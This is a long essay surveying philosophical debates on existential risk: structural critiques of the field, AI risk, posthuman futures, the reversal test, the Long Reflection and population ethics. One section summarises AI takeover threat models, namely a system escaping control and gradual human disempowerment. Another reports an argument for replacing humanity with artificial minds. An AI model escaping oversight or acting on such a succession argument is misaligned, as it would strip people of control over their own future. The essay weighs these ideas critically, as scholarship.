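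Kemp's best evidence concerns fossil fuels. For decades the industry paid scientists to cast doubt on climate research and set up fake community groups. Exxon worked through a trade association from the 1980s to discredit the science and block international policy. This is strong evidence that a small group obstructed the response to a hazard, but weaker evidence that a small group produced it. On Oxfam's figures, which Kemp cites, the richest 1 per cent of people accounted for 15 per cent of emissions from 1990 to 2015. That is a huge share for so few people, but everyone else accounted for the other 85 per cent. The richest tenth, who accounted for 52 per cent, number several hundred million and include many ordinary families in rich countries.

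In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Kemp describes much older predecessors of these groups. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society that rests on domination. The Tyee (2025) reports that Kemp treats great cities and monuments as the vanity projects of gangsters, and finds that some "dark ages" were oddly happy for the people who lived through them. According to the publisher, Penguin (2025), Kemp concludes that we now live in a single global Goliath, so the next collapse is likely to be worldwide, fast and irreversible unless we learn to control this Goliath democratically.

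Inequality plays the largest part in this history. In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), Kemp presents it as a main cause of ecological and social collapse over the past 12,000 years. But inequality may simply grow as a state ages. Cremer and Kemp cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality within countries rises until plague, revolution, mass war or state collapse reduces it. If he is right, any state that lasts a long time will be very unequal when it falls, whatever brings it down. To show that inequality helps cause collapse, we'd therefore need to know whether equally old but less unequal states did better under similar pressure.

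The interests of powerful groups can also decide which technology a society adopts. Cremer and Kemp give the example of steam power. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but a mill had to stand beside a suitable river, while a factory owner could put a steam engine in a town full of people desperate for work. On this account, owners chose coal-fired steam because it gave them easier access to labour.

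This is a good example against the idea that the best machine always wins, but a weaker one against the idea that competition decides which machine wins. Cheap, plentiful labour was an advantage to a factory owner, and an owner who stayed by the river out of concern for his workers might have lost business to one who didn't. The case does suggest that different labour laws, or a different distribution of wealth, could have changed which technology was most profitable.

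### Risk and global justice

In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) approaches the same question through international politics. Her title refers to the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried mainly that individuals or small groups might cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. She accepts that concern, but individuals act within economic and legal systems that make some actions profitable and others difficult. She thinks we misunderstand a risk if we ignore who causes it and who suffers from it.

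Jones's main example is climate change. The United States produced about 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, the European Union and Britain another 22 per cent, and Africa around 3 per cent. Yet the countries most exposed and vulnerable to climate change are mostly poor. Jones therefore objects when Ord describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everybody's choices. She has a similar objection to Liu and colleagues, who class it as an indirect result of arrangements made for other purposes.

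She also points to rules that make the problem harder to solve. Investment treaties allow foreign companies to challenge a government that taxes carbon or refuses a permit to drill. By 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than a tenth of their revenue on debt repayments, money they couldn't use to prepare for floods or droughts. Patents have reduced poorer countries' imports of solar technology. Each of these rules affects how much carbon the world emits or how many people those emissions harm, though none appears on a list of hazards.

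Justice can matter even to someone who cares only about total risk. The atmosphere warms by the same amount whoever burns the coal, but poor countries have a say in any global agreement, and for three decades they have resisted terms that would have them cut emissions without help from the countries that emitted most. Jones thinks governments will meet the same resistance over other risks if they leave justice out. She has worked through only one case, and acknowledges that the links between injustice and nuclear war, volcanoes or AI need more research. Colonial history may affect who starves after a volcanic eruption, for example, though it doesn't cause the eruption.

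### Gradual catastrophe from AI

The best-known stories about AI and extinction involve a single system that escapes control and overpowers us. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived brings them down. In the survival formula, a decisive risk is a sudden spike in h(t), and an accumulative one is a slow rise.

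Liu and colleagues had already suggested that automated propaganda, cyberattacks and unemployment might damage international cooperation, leaving governments less able to deal with AI or anything else. They also showed how one application of AI could affect several risks at once. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictator find his opponents and reveal the hidden missiles on which nuclear deterrence depends.

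The difficulty with accumulative risk is knowing when harms accumulate. Societies repair themselves as well as decay, and people have adapted to printing, radio and television, all of which helped propagandists. Accumulated harms would cause an existential catastrophe only if the damage outpaced the repairs and the final collapse was permanent. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to think this is possible, but it is very hard to say how likely it is.

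Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, that need weakens. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and voters whose taxes no longer fund the state find it harder to influence it. People could lose control without any AI system seizing power, even if each system did what its owner wanted, because the owners would be competing with each other.

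Oil states offer a rough precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens and often gives them little say. But Norway suggests a limit to the argument, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward. Whether people lose their influence may therefore depend on how well they protect it while they are still needed, which is the kind of political choice that structural critics want us to study.

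Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share the critics' dislike of technological determinism but not their sense of emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised factories and homes around it. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, giving institutions time to respond. They would put most effort into resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover. They worry that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

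Their forecast depends more on slow adoption than on slow laboratory progress, so a sudden jump in capability wouldn't refute it. The forecast looks least secure where AI companies use their own systems to do AI research, because nobody outside the company has to adopt anything. Even so, they and Kulveit's group agree that the danger depends on how firms and governments use the systems as well as on what the systems can do.

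The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks public debate has lost sight of such choices. In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he complains that people imagine a single near future, in which either we master the machines or they master us, and then judge everything in the present by which outcome it leads to. He accepts thought experiments but says they are only disciplined guesswork. His complaint applies best to people who treat AGI as inevitable, and less well to those who describe a disaster to prevent it, since they are also trying to widen our choices.

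Researchers in the field had also raised structural questions themselves. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who was then running a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, two years before Cremer and Kemp released their paper. They argued that most discussions divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so consider only the last step before the harm. They wanted researchers to also ask how AI changes people's situations, for example by making it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, and how competition affects the care that developers take. The field therefore did not ignore such questions, though its most widely read books gave them less space than the hazards.

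### Why an endogenous hazard can be hard to control

A hazard can be hard to stop even when people create it. Kemp comes close to overlooking this when he argues that concentrated responsibility should make interventions easier to target. It may do so, since a regulator can find Exxon more easily than a billion motorists. But by his own account, companies like Exxon have spent decades defeating attempts to regulate them, so their concentrated wealth and power also make them hard to control.

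Rivalry can make a hazard hard to control even when nobody wants it. For example, two companies might each be able to skip a safety test. If only one skips it, that company takes 10 units of profit from the other. But each skipped test also raises the risk of an accident, which lowers each company's expected profit by 5 units.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 0, B 0 | A −15, B +5 |
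| **A skips** | A +5, B −15 | A −10, B −10 |

A is 5 units better off skipping the test whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore skip it and end up 10 units worse off than if both had tested. They create the hazard entirely themselves, yet neither can reduce it alone without losing out. They need an agreement that each can check or a regulator with power over both, and no such regulator exists when the rivals are states.

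Not every endogenous hazard has this form. Kemp argues that climate change doesn't, because a country that gives up fossil fuels gains cleaner air and better health whatever other countries do. One study he cites estimated that fossil fuel particles caused 10.2 million deaths in 2012. If he is right, the main obstacle to cutting emissions is the people who would lose money. Governments could then make progress by compensating or defeating them at home, whereas countries racing to build a weapon need to reassure each other first.

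An endogenous hazard can also become more like an exogenous one over time. A laboratory can't take back the genome of a dangerous virus once it has published it, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after a government changes its policy. Each generation inherits the hazards created by earlier choices much as it inherits the threat of asteroids. Even when it can no longer remove a hazard, it can reduce its vulnerability and exposure to it.

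## Is failing to reach a posthuman future a catastrophe?

If humanity lived well and fairly for the next billion years but made no major technical progress, there would be 40 million generations of good lives, at 25 years to a generation. Bostrom would count this future as an existential catastrophe because humanity would never reach technological maturity, and he lists "plateauing" as one way of failing. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion good years in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they think many people would find hard to accept.

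Extinction and the plateau can belong to the same category without being equally bad, but on Bostrom's estimates they are nearly so to someone who simply adds up lives. The plateau resembles the future behind his cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, while his estimate for emulated brains was 10⁵². The plateau therefore contains one part in 10³⁶ of the lives he thought possible, compared with none after extinction.

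That person should also be willing to gamble away the plateau. Suppose its people could build a machine that had a one in a million chance of bringing about the 10⁵² lives and would otherwise kill everyone. The gamble is worth 10⁴⁶ lives in expectation, compared with 10¹⁶ for staying on the plateau. Most of us would refuse it, and we could still agree that posthuman lives would be wonderful.

Whether posthuman life would be better than ours is a separate question from whether missing it would be a catastrophe. In his summary of the essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom answers only the first, claiming that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. He is more tentative about the second than his classification suggests, writing in 2013 that permanently ruling out such a transformation "may itself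 constitute an existential catastrophe".

### The appeal of posthuman life

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) argues for posthuman life through a letter from one of the reader's possible future selves. The future self asks you to remember the best moment of your life, perhaps in love or in conversation with friends. You may have wondered why life couldn't always be like that, but an hour later the feeling had gone. Bostrom says this is because we "are not built for lasting bliss". If he is right, our bodies and brains set the limit, and technology might raise it.

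He proposes three changes. The first is to secure life by curing diseases, above all ageing, and eventually by moving our minds to something more durable than our bodies. The second is to expand our minds, because there may be goods that none of us can appreciate, just as a person with no ear for music doesn't know what she is missing. The third is to raise well-being by removing misery and then making enjoyment deeper and more common.

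Ord makes a similar but more sober case in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. He takes our best experiences as a sign of how good life could become, sees no reason to think human minds have reached the limit, and suggests that keeping humanity exactly as it is forever might waste most of our potential.

Most of us have had a few hours far better than the rest, so it is reasonable to think that whole lives could be better than they are. It's much harder to assess goods that nobody can yet imagine. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer the analogy of a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained relatives of several million years ago, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe couldn't have foreseen benefits such as poetry and humour, or dangers such as nuclear weapons. The change would also have left no *Australopithecus* in the world.

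### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that people oppose human enhancement partly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their unreliable service, and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable one.

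The reversal test is meant to detect this bias. Applied to intelligence, it works as follows:

1. Ask whether a safe way of making everybody more intelligent would have good consequences overall.
2. If you think it wouldn't, ask whether making everybody less intelligent would.
3. If you reject that too, you are committed to thinking that our present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
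4. Of all the levels we might have had, very few are local optima. It would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one, so you owe an explanation.
5. If you can't find a good one, you have reason to suspect that you favour our present level only because it is the present level.

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. Evolution might already have given us the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. They reply that evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and that our ancestors did not need algebra. The transition might be too difficult, but we would go through it only once and keep the benefits. The change might be too risky, but cleverer people might also be better at stopping pandemics. Lastly, we might have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. Even so, present people could benefit, and anyone who thinks lead paint is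 bad because it harms the brain should also care about something that improves it.

They then present a second version, the double reversal test. A poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and everyone takes it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will soon be cleverer than they ever were. Almost nobody would say that people should add more poison to the water to prevent this. But then it seems people should have welcomed the therapy even if there had never been any poison, since they would have ended up with the same intelligence.

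The test doesn't favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean new clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious gain, so we can reject it and still pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel also seems to pass, because he thinks parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, rather than the same amount.

I find no easy way around the test's requirement for an explanation when the improvements in intelligence are small, and opponents who rely on bad consequences do seem obliged to give one.

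Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, such as becoming posthuman, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Even if a slightly cleverer population would be better off, one a thousand times cleverer might not be. Another footnote suggests reaching the large change by small steps, through a long series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and a recovery. It never seems right to put the poison back. But we are judging the hundredth step now, with little idea of what people would be like by then.

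Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof. Another respectable kind of conservatism doesn't depend on consequences. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing, such as an old college or a friend, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone can value humanity in this way without claiming that our intelligence is at a peak.

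The people on the plateau could also answer the test. They have survived for a billion years with their current technology and have no experience with anything more powerful. Even if the test showed that they would be better off with more powerful technology, it wouldn't show that they had suffered a catastrophe. A man who never learns to play an instrument may miss a great deal, but we don't usually call his life a disaster.

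### Love, justice and an enhanced caste

Cremer and Kemp complain that purpose, virtue, love and justice have no central place in the techno-utopian future. The complaint about love is hard to reconcile with *Letter from Utopia*, which includes love and friendship among its examples of life at its best. The complaint about justice fits the letter much better, because the letter-writer declines to give advice on politics, while admitting that politics may be decisive, and says almost nothing about who will have power over whom.

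That omission matters if only some people can afford the three transformations. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods point out that no new technology has ever been equally available to everyone. They fear that people who got longer lives or better minds first could permanently dominate the rest.

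Bostrom and Ord respond to the worry about unequal access by asking whether, if it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer, it would be good for them to suffer slight brain damage. They also ask whether nobody should have had AIDS drugs, or learned to read, until everyone could. These are good answers to someone who objects to inequality as such. But an enhanced ruling class might gain a lot of power over other people, whereas a patient who takes an AIDS drug gains none. Bostrom could accept this without giving up his goal, since permanent rule by such a class would count as a flawed realisation of technological maturity, and so as an existential catastrophe. The objection is then about how to get to a posthuman future, and whether we can trust the people likely to arrive first.

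### Mortality and meaning

Schuster and Woods also think researchers on existential risk have ignored what "existential" means in philosophy. For existentialists such as Simone de Beauvoir, a person is someone who can die, depends on others, and has to make sense of her life without any guarantee. On this view, we care about things because both we and they are fragile. Bostrom treats that fragility as a problem to solve, and Schuster and Woods say he wants to "de-existentialize the human". They compare this to playing chess against a program that always wins, which they doubt is still a game.

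People still play chess with each other, though, decades after computers overtook them. And if a limited lifespan gives life its meaning, we can ask whether a shorter one would give it more. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this in 2003. It worried that very long lives might be worth less, but said it wouldn't want to shorten the lives we have. Bostrom and Ord thought the Council should have explained why the present lifespan would be about right. Bostrom's posthumans aren't immortal in any case, since his letter-writer expects to die eventually.

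Dependence on other people is a better basis for the objection than death. If you could edit your own desires and needed nobody, it isn't clear what your friendships would rest on. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on a later book of Bostrom's, raises a related worry. Engineers who could alter brains could easily make everyone feel that life was full of meaning, but the feeling might be unjustified, a kind of cheating. Bostrom shares some of this caution, and his letter-writer warns that every emotion has a function and advises us to "go easy" on engineering paradise until we are wise enough.

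The philosopher Ray Brassier, whom Schuster and Woods discuss at length, argues the other side from a left-wing position. He asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as given, and wants us to remake the human condition to make it more just. Schuster and Woods answer that the power to remake everything is also the power to destroy it. But they don't think nature should be left pristine, and they welcome technology that helps people live together, so they and Brassier disagree mainly about how far to remake the human condition.

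An earlier chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, makes their most telling argument, that Bostrom's definition turns a possible future into an obligatory one. It also notes that he classes genocide as a local risk. The contrast with the plateau is startling, because a billion years of contentment counts as an existential catastrophe while the annihilation of a whole people doesn't. Bostrom is sorting events by scope and permanence, and he calls such atrocities tragic. Still, a reader who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean the worst thing that can happen will badly misjudge both cases.

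### The Long Reflection

Ord responds to disagreement about the best future by proposing to put off the decision. In *The Precipice*, he recommends that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. People would then spend perhaps centuries in the Long Reflection, working out what kind of future would be best before trying to bring it about. Until then, he thinks we should avoid choices we can't reverse.

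The plan is circular if, as Cremer and Kemp argue, we can't secure a potential we haven't defined. Suppose someone proposes a permanent worldwide ban on heritable gene editing. A transhumanist would see the ban as destroying much of our potential, while someone who shares Sandel's outlook might see it as protecting what matters most. Whoever is in charge of existential security has to decide whether to allow the ban before the Long Reflection can settle which view is right.

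Defenders can reply that extinction is bad on nearly every view, and that in other cases we can see the value of keeping our options open without having a final answer. Suppose you are evenly divided between two moral views. On one, a posthuman future is worth 100 and the plateau 10. On the other, a posthuman future is worth nothing and the plateau 100. If you choose now, the posthuman future has an expected value of 50 and the plateau 55. If you wait until you know which view is right and then choose, you get 100. Waiting is the best policy even with a 40 per cent chance of losing everything in the meantime, because its expected value is still 60.

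The sum depends on reflection finding the right answer and people acting on it, which is a lot to expect of a process lasting centuries. Keeping options open is not neutral either. We'd have to preserve the science and industry that could also kill us in order to keep a posthuman future available, and we might have to stop anyone from creating superior beings while the reflection lasted in order to keep a purely human one available. Ord himself recognises that protecting our potential means locking in some constraints.

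This defence also changes what counts as a catastrophe. If our potential consists of the options open to us, the people on the plateau have lost nothing so long as they could still change course, even if each of the 40 million generations considers doing so and decides against it. Humanity would suffer a catastrophe only if it lost the ability to choose, for example because a tyrant banned all research for ever. This position is more attractive than Bostrom's, but it gives up his claim that never reaching technological maturity is enough to count as a catastrophe.

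### Would digital successors be our survival?

*Letter from Utopia* is written on behalf of several kinds of being, including "possible artificial persons that you might one day create". Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could in principle continue through these artificial people after the last human had died. In *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of ideas about the subject, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who wants only to avoid final extinction could be content with terminal extinction as long as successors remained.

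Some people in AI expect other beings to succeed humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that no single authority can stop researchers from figuring out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He added that we can choose whether to regard these successors as part of humanity.

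Torres calls the view that our species ought to be replaced "pro-extinctionism", and thinks it is more common among technologists than the public realises. Torres also argues that a plan to create posthumans can amount to pro-extinctionism in practice, even if its supporters want ordinary humans to survive alongside posthumans, because the posthumans might push them aside. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about AI replacing human workers and soldiers suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it.

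Much depends on how the succession happens. Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement to growing up: a child's mind changes profoundly, but we don't think the adult has replaced her. If people changed themselves gradually and willingly, it would be natural to say humanity had survived in a new form. Separate digital minds that took over the economy would be our successors only in the sense that we had built them. We might be proud of them, as parents are of their children, but having children doesn't make it acceptable to kill the parents.

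Even a total utilitarian has reason to hesitate, because the digital successors might not be conscious, and then nobody would enjoy the future they built. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Sutton's suggestion that we can choose to see them as part of humanity doesn't help, because that choice wouldn't make them conscious.

### MacAskill's turn to better futures

A future can contain plenty of intelligent beings and still be a poor one, a point central to MacAskill's recent work. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways to improve the long-run future, which are surviving, by reducing the risk of extinction or of a takeover by AI, and flourishing, by making the future better if we do survive. MacAskill thinks the two deserve roughly the same priority. He considers flourishing the larger and more neglected problem, but probably the harder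 one to make progress on.

Improving the future could add more value than making survival more likely. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a future in which we survive would achieve 25 per cent of its potential value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 25 per cent. Making the future as good as possible if we survive, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80 per cent. The second gain is 12 times as large as the first, though the calculation doesn't measure how difficult it would be to achieve.

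The essays partly answer the critics. If MacAskill is right, surviving the next century and reaching technological maturity isn't nearly enough, and longtermists need to think about justice, power and the treatment of digital minds. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted from "existential ethics". He has continued in this direction, publishing *Viatopia* and, with Guive Assadi, *Beyond Existential Risk* in January 2026, according to Forethought, the research organisation behind the essays. A sympathetic reader, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, finds the central argument surprisingly robust but thinks the series often speculates too much about how the future will go.

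The essays don't answer the question of who decides what a great future is, and they make the plateau look worse. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, which we would probably have to aim at deliberately. The billion good years on Earth fall very far short of that target, but so do most posthuman civilisations. If nearly every future falls so far short of the best, falling short can't be what makes one of them a catastrophe.

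## Is it a loss if future people never exist?

Many people think human extinction would be a tragedy, but Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that they agree less about why. For a total utilitarian, most of the loss would be the happy people who are never born, and the deaths would be a tiny part of it. Much of the case for strong longtermism depends on whether it is a loss when such people never exist.

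The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought the difference between extinction and a war that kills 99 per cent of people was very much greater than the difference between that war and peace. He expected most people to say the opposite.

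Suppose eight billion people are alive, any survivors rebuild, and 10¹⁶ people would live in the future (Bostrom's cautious estimate). Each step then results in the loss of the following number of lives.

| Who counts | From peace to 99 per cent dead | From 99 per cent dead to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live | 7.92 billion | 80 million, plus 10¹⁶ |
| Only people alive now | 7.92 billion | 80 million |

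On the total view, the step to extinction is more than a million times as bad as the step before it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If "somebody" means somebody alive now, the step to extinction is about a hundredth as bad as the step before it.

Parfit's answer depends on the survivors recovering. If the 80 million had only a 40 per cent chance of rebuilding, the war that killed 99 per cent would already have eliminated 60 per cent of the expected future, and even a total utilitarian would say that the step from peace to that war was bigger than the step from that war to extinction.

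The philosopher Kieran Setiya holds the view that Parfit expected most people to hold. According to City Journal, he finds it natural to think that wiping out 99 per cent of humanity would be almost as bad as extinction, whereas MacAskill thinks extinction would be much worse. Researchers have since surveyed the public on similar questions, but the results can't establish who is right.

### People as containers

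Critics object that total utilitarians treat people as containers that matter only for the wellbeing they hold. The philosopher Tom Regan compared the individual in utilitarian theory to a cup, which has no value itself but holds a liquid that does.

If you painlessly killed a man with 50 units of well-being ahead of him and created a woman who will have 60, the total would go up by 10, so on the total view the swap is an improvement. Utilitarians can point out that a policy of such killings would spread fear and grief, but most of us think the man loses something that her happiness can't make up for.

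The same swap could involve killing all eight billion people instead of one man. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources.

A utilitarian might answer that she cares about well-being for the sake of the people who have it. I think this answer works well for people who exist or will exist. It's less clear what it means to create someone for their own sake, since if we don't create them, no one has missed out.

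### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit also found a problem for the total view, which ranks outcomes by adding up the welfare of everyone in them. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, at 100 units of welfare each, have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view their world is better. However good the lives in the smaller population, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better on this view. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

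Owen Clifton raises a problem for the total utilitarian account of extinction in an abstract published by Queen's University. Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more net happiness in total than a utopia. On the total view, losing the dystopia would then be worse, although hardly anyone would mourn it more.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to count an added life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level. If the level is 5, the wonderful lives are worth 95 each and the barely tolerable ones −4 each, so the smaller population is better. But this rule also implies that adding one person in torment, at −100, is better than adding 50 people with mildly good lives, at 2 each, because the tormented life makes the world worse by 105 and the mildly good lives make it worse by 150.

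Another response is to judge outcomes by average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a case with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them alone and create new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian will create the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian never will, no matter how many there would be, because the average would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2. The argument from the size of the future therefore seems to fail if averages are what matter.

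### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem is Parfit's best-known objection to the simpler view that only harm to particular people counts. Mogensen raised it against a duty to put the far future first. Suppose a government can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up would make people now alive slightly richer, but in 200 years people would live at 40 units instead of 80. The two policies would also lead to different jobs and marriages, and to children being conceived at different times, so after 200 years hardly anybody would exist under both.

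The people living at 40 have lives worth living, so the government hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most of us think it did something wrong.

Conservation looks better if we compare the two populations without asking whether they contain the same people. But we then need a way to compare populations of different sizes, and adding up total wellbeing leads back to the repugnant conclusion. Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that avoided both problems and never found one that satisfied him.

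### Harms to people who are alive

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tries to explain why extinction is bad without counting the missing lives. She considers four reasons: it would stop millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them. She accepts only the last two because she is a contractualist. Contractualists think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and in T. M. Scanlon's version each person can object only on her own behalf. This rules out the first two reasons, because people who never exist can't object and nobody can object on behalf of civilisation.

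This view gives us strong reasons to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone, but no reason to want a large future population, or any future population for its own sake. If everybody freely chose not to have children, and the last generation somehow lived in comfort, nobody would have a complaint.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that we can fail people by not benefiting them as well as by burdening them. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that a good life is good for the person who has it even though it isn't *better* for her than never existing. By not creating her, we choose an outcome that is less good for people. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that contractualists already accept something similar for bad lives, since creating a child for a life of misery would presumably wrong her. It's odd to exclude the benefits of a good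 life if the burdens of a miserable one can count, since both come with existence.

Almost everything we do prevents some possible person from existing, so if all of them had a full complaint, almost everything we do would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to existence can be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway. They concede that nothing in their argument would force a contractualist to change her mind.

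Even if a possible person could complain about never existing, contractualists who follow Scanlon wouldn't add her complaint to anyone else's, because they compare complaints one person at a time. Her complaint might count against extinction, but it wouldn't get 10¹⁶ times stronger if 10¹⁶ others shared it.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) rejects the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. He argues instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. His reasons, which Finneron-Burns quotes, include our capacity for language, rational thought, morality, art, music and science, and our sense of history.

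We can cherish something without wanting more of it. We can want the Great Sphinx to last, for example, without wanting a second one. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest. Trees die, so anyone who wants to keep the forest has to keep planting, just as anyone who wants humanity to last has to want new people. I don't think this weakens Frick's view much, because replacing trees is not the same as enlarging the forest. His view does require enough future people to keep humanity going and flourishing, though no one can say exactly how many that is.

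A total utilitarian has no reason in principle to prefer a long history to a short one with the same number of equally happy lives. Trillions of people living at once and then going extinct would be just as good as the same lives spread over a million years. Frick can explain why most of us would prefer the long history. He also imagines generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that anyone came before them. He thinks the species would survive in that case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone.

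It's harder to see how Frick should compare the losses in Parfit's two wars. The war that kills 99 per cent of people takes 7.92 billion lives but leaves humanity in existence. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths and the loss of humanity itself. Frick's account doesn't put a number on the value of humanity, so people who accept it could still disagree about whether this further loss is greater than the loss of the first 7.92 billion lives.

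Parfit noticed that people who care little about the sum of happiness might still agree with him about extinction. They most value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these would come in later centuries. Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes a similar view, that we should care about the "continuation of the human story" rather than its size because we have "unfinished business" with injustice and ignorance. Finishing it might take a long time but wouldn't obviously require more people.

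### Why we need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early or is in pain, but no more children will be born. Scheffler thinks many of us would feel that our lives were losing their purpose. A researcher might see little point in working on a cancer treatment that won't be ready for 50 years, and even novels and scholarship might seem less worthwhile with no later generations to read them.

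Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's later work, lists his four kinds of reason for caring about future generations: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. We have reasons of interest because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after us. We may also love humanity, and if we value things such as music or a language, we want them to last. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them for much of the point of what we do. Scheffler thinks utilitarians misdescribe these reasons when they treat concern for the future as a duty motivated by sympathy.

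Crocker (2021) quotes the claim that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue", but doubts that the causal part matters so much. If we died out and somebody rebuilt humanity from stored embryos, the new people's connection to us would be unfamiliar, but we might still be glad that people were reading our books.

A series of modestly sized generations would satisfy either of them. Scheffler's reasons don't favour a trillion successors over a few billion. The reasons of interest also seem to weaken the further off extinction is. Hardly any work done today would lose its point if humanity ended in a million years, although the people alive then would have the same reasons to mind that we have now.

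### Is it neutral to create happy people?

Setiya describes longtermists as seeing human history so far as tiny compared with the future, like a trip to the chemist's compared with a mission to Mars. He objects to MacAskill that creating happy lives may be morally neutral, as Narveson held. If so, the loss of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Parfit's example doesn't make extinction any worse, and MacAskill loses his main reason for thinking that extinction is so much worse than a war with survivors.

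Frick defends neutrality partly by pointing to how we value safety. When we value a safer road, we count the people it will save but not their descendants, even though the descendants' total well-being will be far greater. Beard and Kaczmarek think we leave the descendants out because we know so little about their lives. They add that we do count people not yet born when we set out to help them, for example by funding genetic research.

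Most people also feel that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this feeling comes partly from respect for the couple's freedom to decide. That seems right to me, so the example can't settle what to think about extinction, since preventing extinction need not involve forcing anyone to have children.

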